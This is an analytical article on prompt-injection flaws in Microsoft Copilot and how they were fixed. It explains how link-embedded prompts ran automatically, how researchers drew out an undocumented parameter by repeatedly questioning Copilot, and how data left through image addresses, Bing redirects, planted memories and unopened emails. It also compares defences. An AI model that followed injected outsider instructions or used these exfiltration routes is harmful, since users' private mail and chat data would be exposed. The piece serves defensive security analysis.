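Users probably did not have to install anything. The link opened Copilot's website, which Microsoft can change without updating users' computers. According to Microsoft (2022), a fix to a cloud service reaches every user at once and usually requires no action from them. When Microsoft later fixed CoSnitch, another flaw in Copilot Personal, it listed the affected product as "Copilot Web" and told customers they did not need to do anything. Microsoft published no equivalent notice for Reprompt, but its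 statement to SecurityWeek did not mention an update. The press may have connected the fix with the Windows updates only because of the date.

iTnews also reported that Reprompt had no CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. That was once normal for online services. Cloud companies used to keep quiet about flaws they had fixed unless customers needed to act, as Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) acknowledges. In the same post, Microsoft promised to issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws even when customers had nothing to install.

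The missing CVE therefore suggests that Microsoft did not consider Reprompt critical, although it has not said so. It did give a critical rating to two later flaws that also let an attacker steal data with one click.

| | Reprompt | CoSnitch | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Copilot Personal | Copilot Personal | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Reported to Microsoft | 31 August 2025 | December 2025 | Date not published |
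| Fixed | By 13 January 2026 | 18 August 2026 | By 4 June 2026 |
| CVE | None, according to iTnews | CVE-2026-24301 | CVE-2026-42824 |
| Microsoft's severity rating | Not published | Critical | Critical |
| Standard severity score | Not published | 8.8 out of 10 | 6.5 out of 10 |

Microsoft may have had good reason to treat CoSnitch as more serious, because the researchers used it to read connected email and change Copilot's memory. But Reprompt has no CVE, so the public has no official record of its severity or of whether Microsoft knew of any attacks. According to the CVE entries for CoSnitch and SearchLeak, Microsoft knew of no attacks using either flaw.

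### Three meanings of "fixed"

A fix for an attack like Reprompt could mean that the published chain no longer works, that prompts in links can no longer run by themselves, or that Copilot no longer follows instructions from outsiders. Microsoft claimed only that it had addressed the published chain. In January, TechRadar reported more broadly that the patch blocked prompt injection attacks through URLs.

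Microsoft's narrower claim is credible. Varonis repeated it and had published enough detail for others to notice if the same prompts still worked, and nobody appears to have reported that they did. However, Varonis attributed the confirmation to Microsoft and did not describe testing the patch.

### Prompts that run from a link

CoSnitch is the main evidence against the broader claim for Copilot Personal. As with Reprompt, one click made Copilot run an attacker's prompt and send out private data. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, before the Reprompt patch, so CoSnitch did not bypass a finished fix. But Microsoft already had the report when it announced that patch, and it took seven more months to release a fix for CoSnitch.

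The researchers found the flaw by questioning Copilot about itself. When they asked how a prompt could run without the user's involvement, Copilot said it could not. They kept asking why, and each refusal included another technical detail. Eventually Copilot named an undocumented parameter and described the protections that were supposed to have disabled it. A language model can easily invent details about its own software, but the researchers confirmed this answer by adding the parameter to a link. The prompt ran as soon as the page loaded.

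Varonis's two accounts conflict on whether the q parameter could run a prompt without this addition. The complete example link in its Reprompt post had no second parameter.

Microsoft may have changed how the q parameter worked, possibly in the January patch, since Varonis published its description of CoSnitch only in August 2026. But if the researchers already needed the undocumented parameter when they reported CoSnitch in December, Microsoft must have made the change by then, perhaps as a first response to Reprompt. Copilot's mention of disabled parameters is consistent with a series of partial fixes but doesn't show when Microsoft made them.

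Microsoft could also have been running different versions of the site for different users, as online services often do during a gradual rollout, or one of the accounts may be imprecise. In the Reprompt post, Varonis advised Copilot Personal users to read prefilled prompts before running them, which was possible only if the prompts did not run automatically. That advice may describe the product after the patch.

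The published evidence does not show which explanation is correct. Four weeks after the patch, Microsoft published a study of "Summarize with AI" links that listed Copilot among the assistants that accept prefilled links. Microsoft wrote that the prompts in such links run when someone clicks, but also that they fill the input box, and it did not distinguish between assistants.

How Microsoft fixed CoSnitch is also unknown. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* speculated that Microsoft had told Copilot not to explain its safeguards. That would have made the parameter harder to discover, but anyone who already knew about it could still have used it in a link. Microsoft's advisory credits three people: one of its own employees, a researcher with no listed employer, and Lior Adar of Varonis. If they found the flaw independently, as the separate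 credits suggest, an attacker could have found it too.

SearchLeak used a prompt in a link to attack Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Reprompt had not affected. When an employee clicked a link to Microsoft's own search page, Copilot treated the search text as instructions. It searched the employee's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image. Microsoft's safeguard turned such images into harmless text only after Copilot had finished its answer, and by then the browser had already requested the image. The page's security rules allowed the request because it went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing then passed the data on by opening an address on the attacker's server.

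In the published attack, Varonis extracted the subject line of an email. Even a subject line can be valuable, because some services put one-time login codes there. Varonis says an attacker could also have reached email contents, calendar entries and company files, since Copilot searches with the employee's permissions.

Varonis reported that Microsoft rated SearchLeak "critical" but left out its severity score. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives a score of 6.5 out of 10, which is medium on the standard scale. The score reflects a serious loss of confidentiality but no ability to alter data or disrupt the service. CoSnitch scored higher because Microsoft judged that it could also do both. SearchLeak's lower score therefore does not show that it put less private data at risk, and a work mailbox may hold far more private data than a consumer's chat history.

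The researchers wrote that they were surprised to find the Reprompt technique working in the enterprise product. Their surprise is understandable, because Microsoft wrote in its 2025 account of its defences that it responds to a report by looking for variants and protecting against the whole class of problem. Varonis told Microsoft about prompts in Copilot links in August 2025, but Varonis later found the same entry point in another Copilot product. Microsoft had either missed this entry point or not finished dealing with it.

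Requiring people to press Enter would be more of a nuisance on a search page than in a chat box, because they expect a shared or saved search link to show results immediately. Microsoft could have kept that convenience by treating the text in the link only as search terms.

TechRadar's statement that the patch blocked attacks through URLs was therefore too broad. Microsoft now describes both CoSnitch and SearchLeak as fully mitigated, but it could have done that by blocking the route through which the data left, so a link may still be able to run a prompt.

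### Instructions from web pages and emails

Another part of CoSnitch worked without a link to Copilot. If a user asked Copilot to summarize a web page, hidden text on the page could make it save an attacker's instruction in its memory, while the user saw an ordinary summary. In one test, Varonis planted a message that a known software vulnerability posed no risk, which could have influenced Copilot's answers in later chats.

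The instruction remained until the user deleted it, and changing the password did not remove it. Microsoft told users they did not need to do anything after the August fix. The fix closed the flaw, but it may not have removed instructions that Copilot had already saved, and the advisory does not cover existing memories. Neither company knew of real attacks, so few people are likely to have such an instruction saved, but anyone concerned can check the memory settings.

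In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with an email the victim did not have to open. As in EchoLeak, Copilot retrieved the email when the victim made an ordinary request. The data then left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. AIAIAI.FYI reported that the code route worked despite a documented block on outgoing traffic. Microsoft closed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November.

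*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the researchers had exposed a similar flaw a year earlier and concluded that "too little progress has been made". Their employer, Cato Networks, sells AI security products and benefits from that conclusion, but the findings show that Copilot still followed instructions from outsiders months after the Reprompt patch. Microsoft had never promised that it wouldn't, and describes reliable detection of indirect prompt injection as an open research problem.

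### Which defences would have broken the chain

Varonis recommended that companies building AI assistants distrust prefilled prompts and keep safeguards active on repeated requests. It also recommended giving the assistant as little access as possible, to limit the kind of damage a trusted insider could do.

Microsoft's strategy includes many of the same measures but assumes that some injections will succeed. Besides Spotlighting, it uses a classifier called Prompt Shields to detect malicious instructions. Fixed rules then limit what data an application can access and how that data can leave. The application asks the user to approve an action where these measures are not enough.

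The table applies these ideas to Reprompt. Some of the measures are specific versions of the companies' more general advice.

| Measure | Effect on Reprompt | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Leave text from a link in the input box | The attack would not start unless the victim pressed Enter | An extra key press for every address-bar shortcut |
| Apply the leak check to every request | Repeating a request would no longer get data past the check | Possibly slower answers, and more addresses altered by mistake |
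| Mark and filter text from web pages | Copilot would be less likely to follow the server's replies | Possibly worse answers, and refusals when a page contains harmless instructions |
| Ask before sending personal data to an unfamiliar site | The victim could stop the first request | Interruptions, which people may learn to approve without reading |
| Keep old chats and memory out of conversations opened from a link | The attacker could obtain much less | No personalised answers in those conversations |
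| Look for unusual series of requests | Microsoft could end the chain after some data had left | Little inconvenience, but more inspection of private activity |

Leaving the text in the box until the user presses Enter gives the most protection for the least inconvenience. But it would not help someone who presses Enter without reading, or someone who asks Copilot to summarize a hostile page.

This is a good argument for Microsoft's layered approach. Microsoft compares it to operating system protections against memory errors, which don't stop programmers from making the errors but make them harder for an attacker to exploit. An assistant that reads the web for its user can't avoid all hostile text, so a second defence is useful even if the first usually works. Reprompt had to get past more than one safeguard, and if a leak check had stayed active, the attacker could still have run a prompt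 but would have obtained much less data.

Layered defenses help only if they stay in place throughout the attack. Copilot's leak check covered only the first request, and the image safeguard in SearchLeak acted after the browser had sent the data. Both failures were in fixed rules, the part of Microsoft's strategy meant to work even when the model made a mistake. They are easier to fix than the model's difficulty with outside instructions, because engineers can test whether a rule applies to every request and takes effect before any data leaves.

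Microsoft is also researching a more general kind of fixed rule in its FIDES project, which uses information-flow control to track where data came from and restrict where it can go. Such a system might still have accepted Reprompt's opening prompt as the user's own. But if it had labelled the user's chat history as private, it could have blocked Copilot from putting a summary of that history into a web address on a stranger's server. Users who wanted Copilot to send something private to another site would then need a way to permit it.
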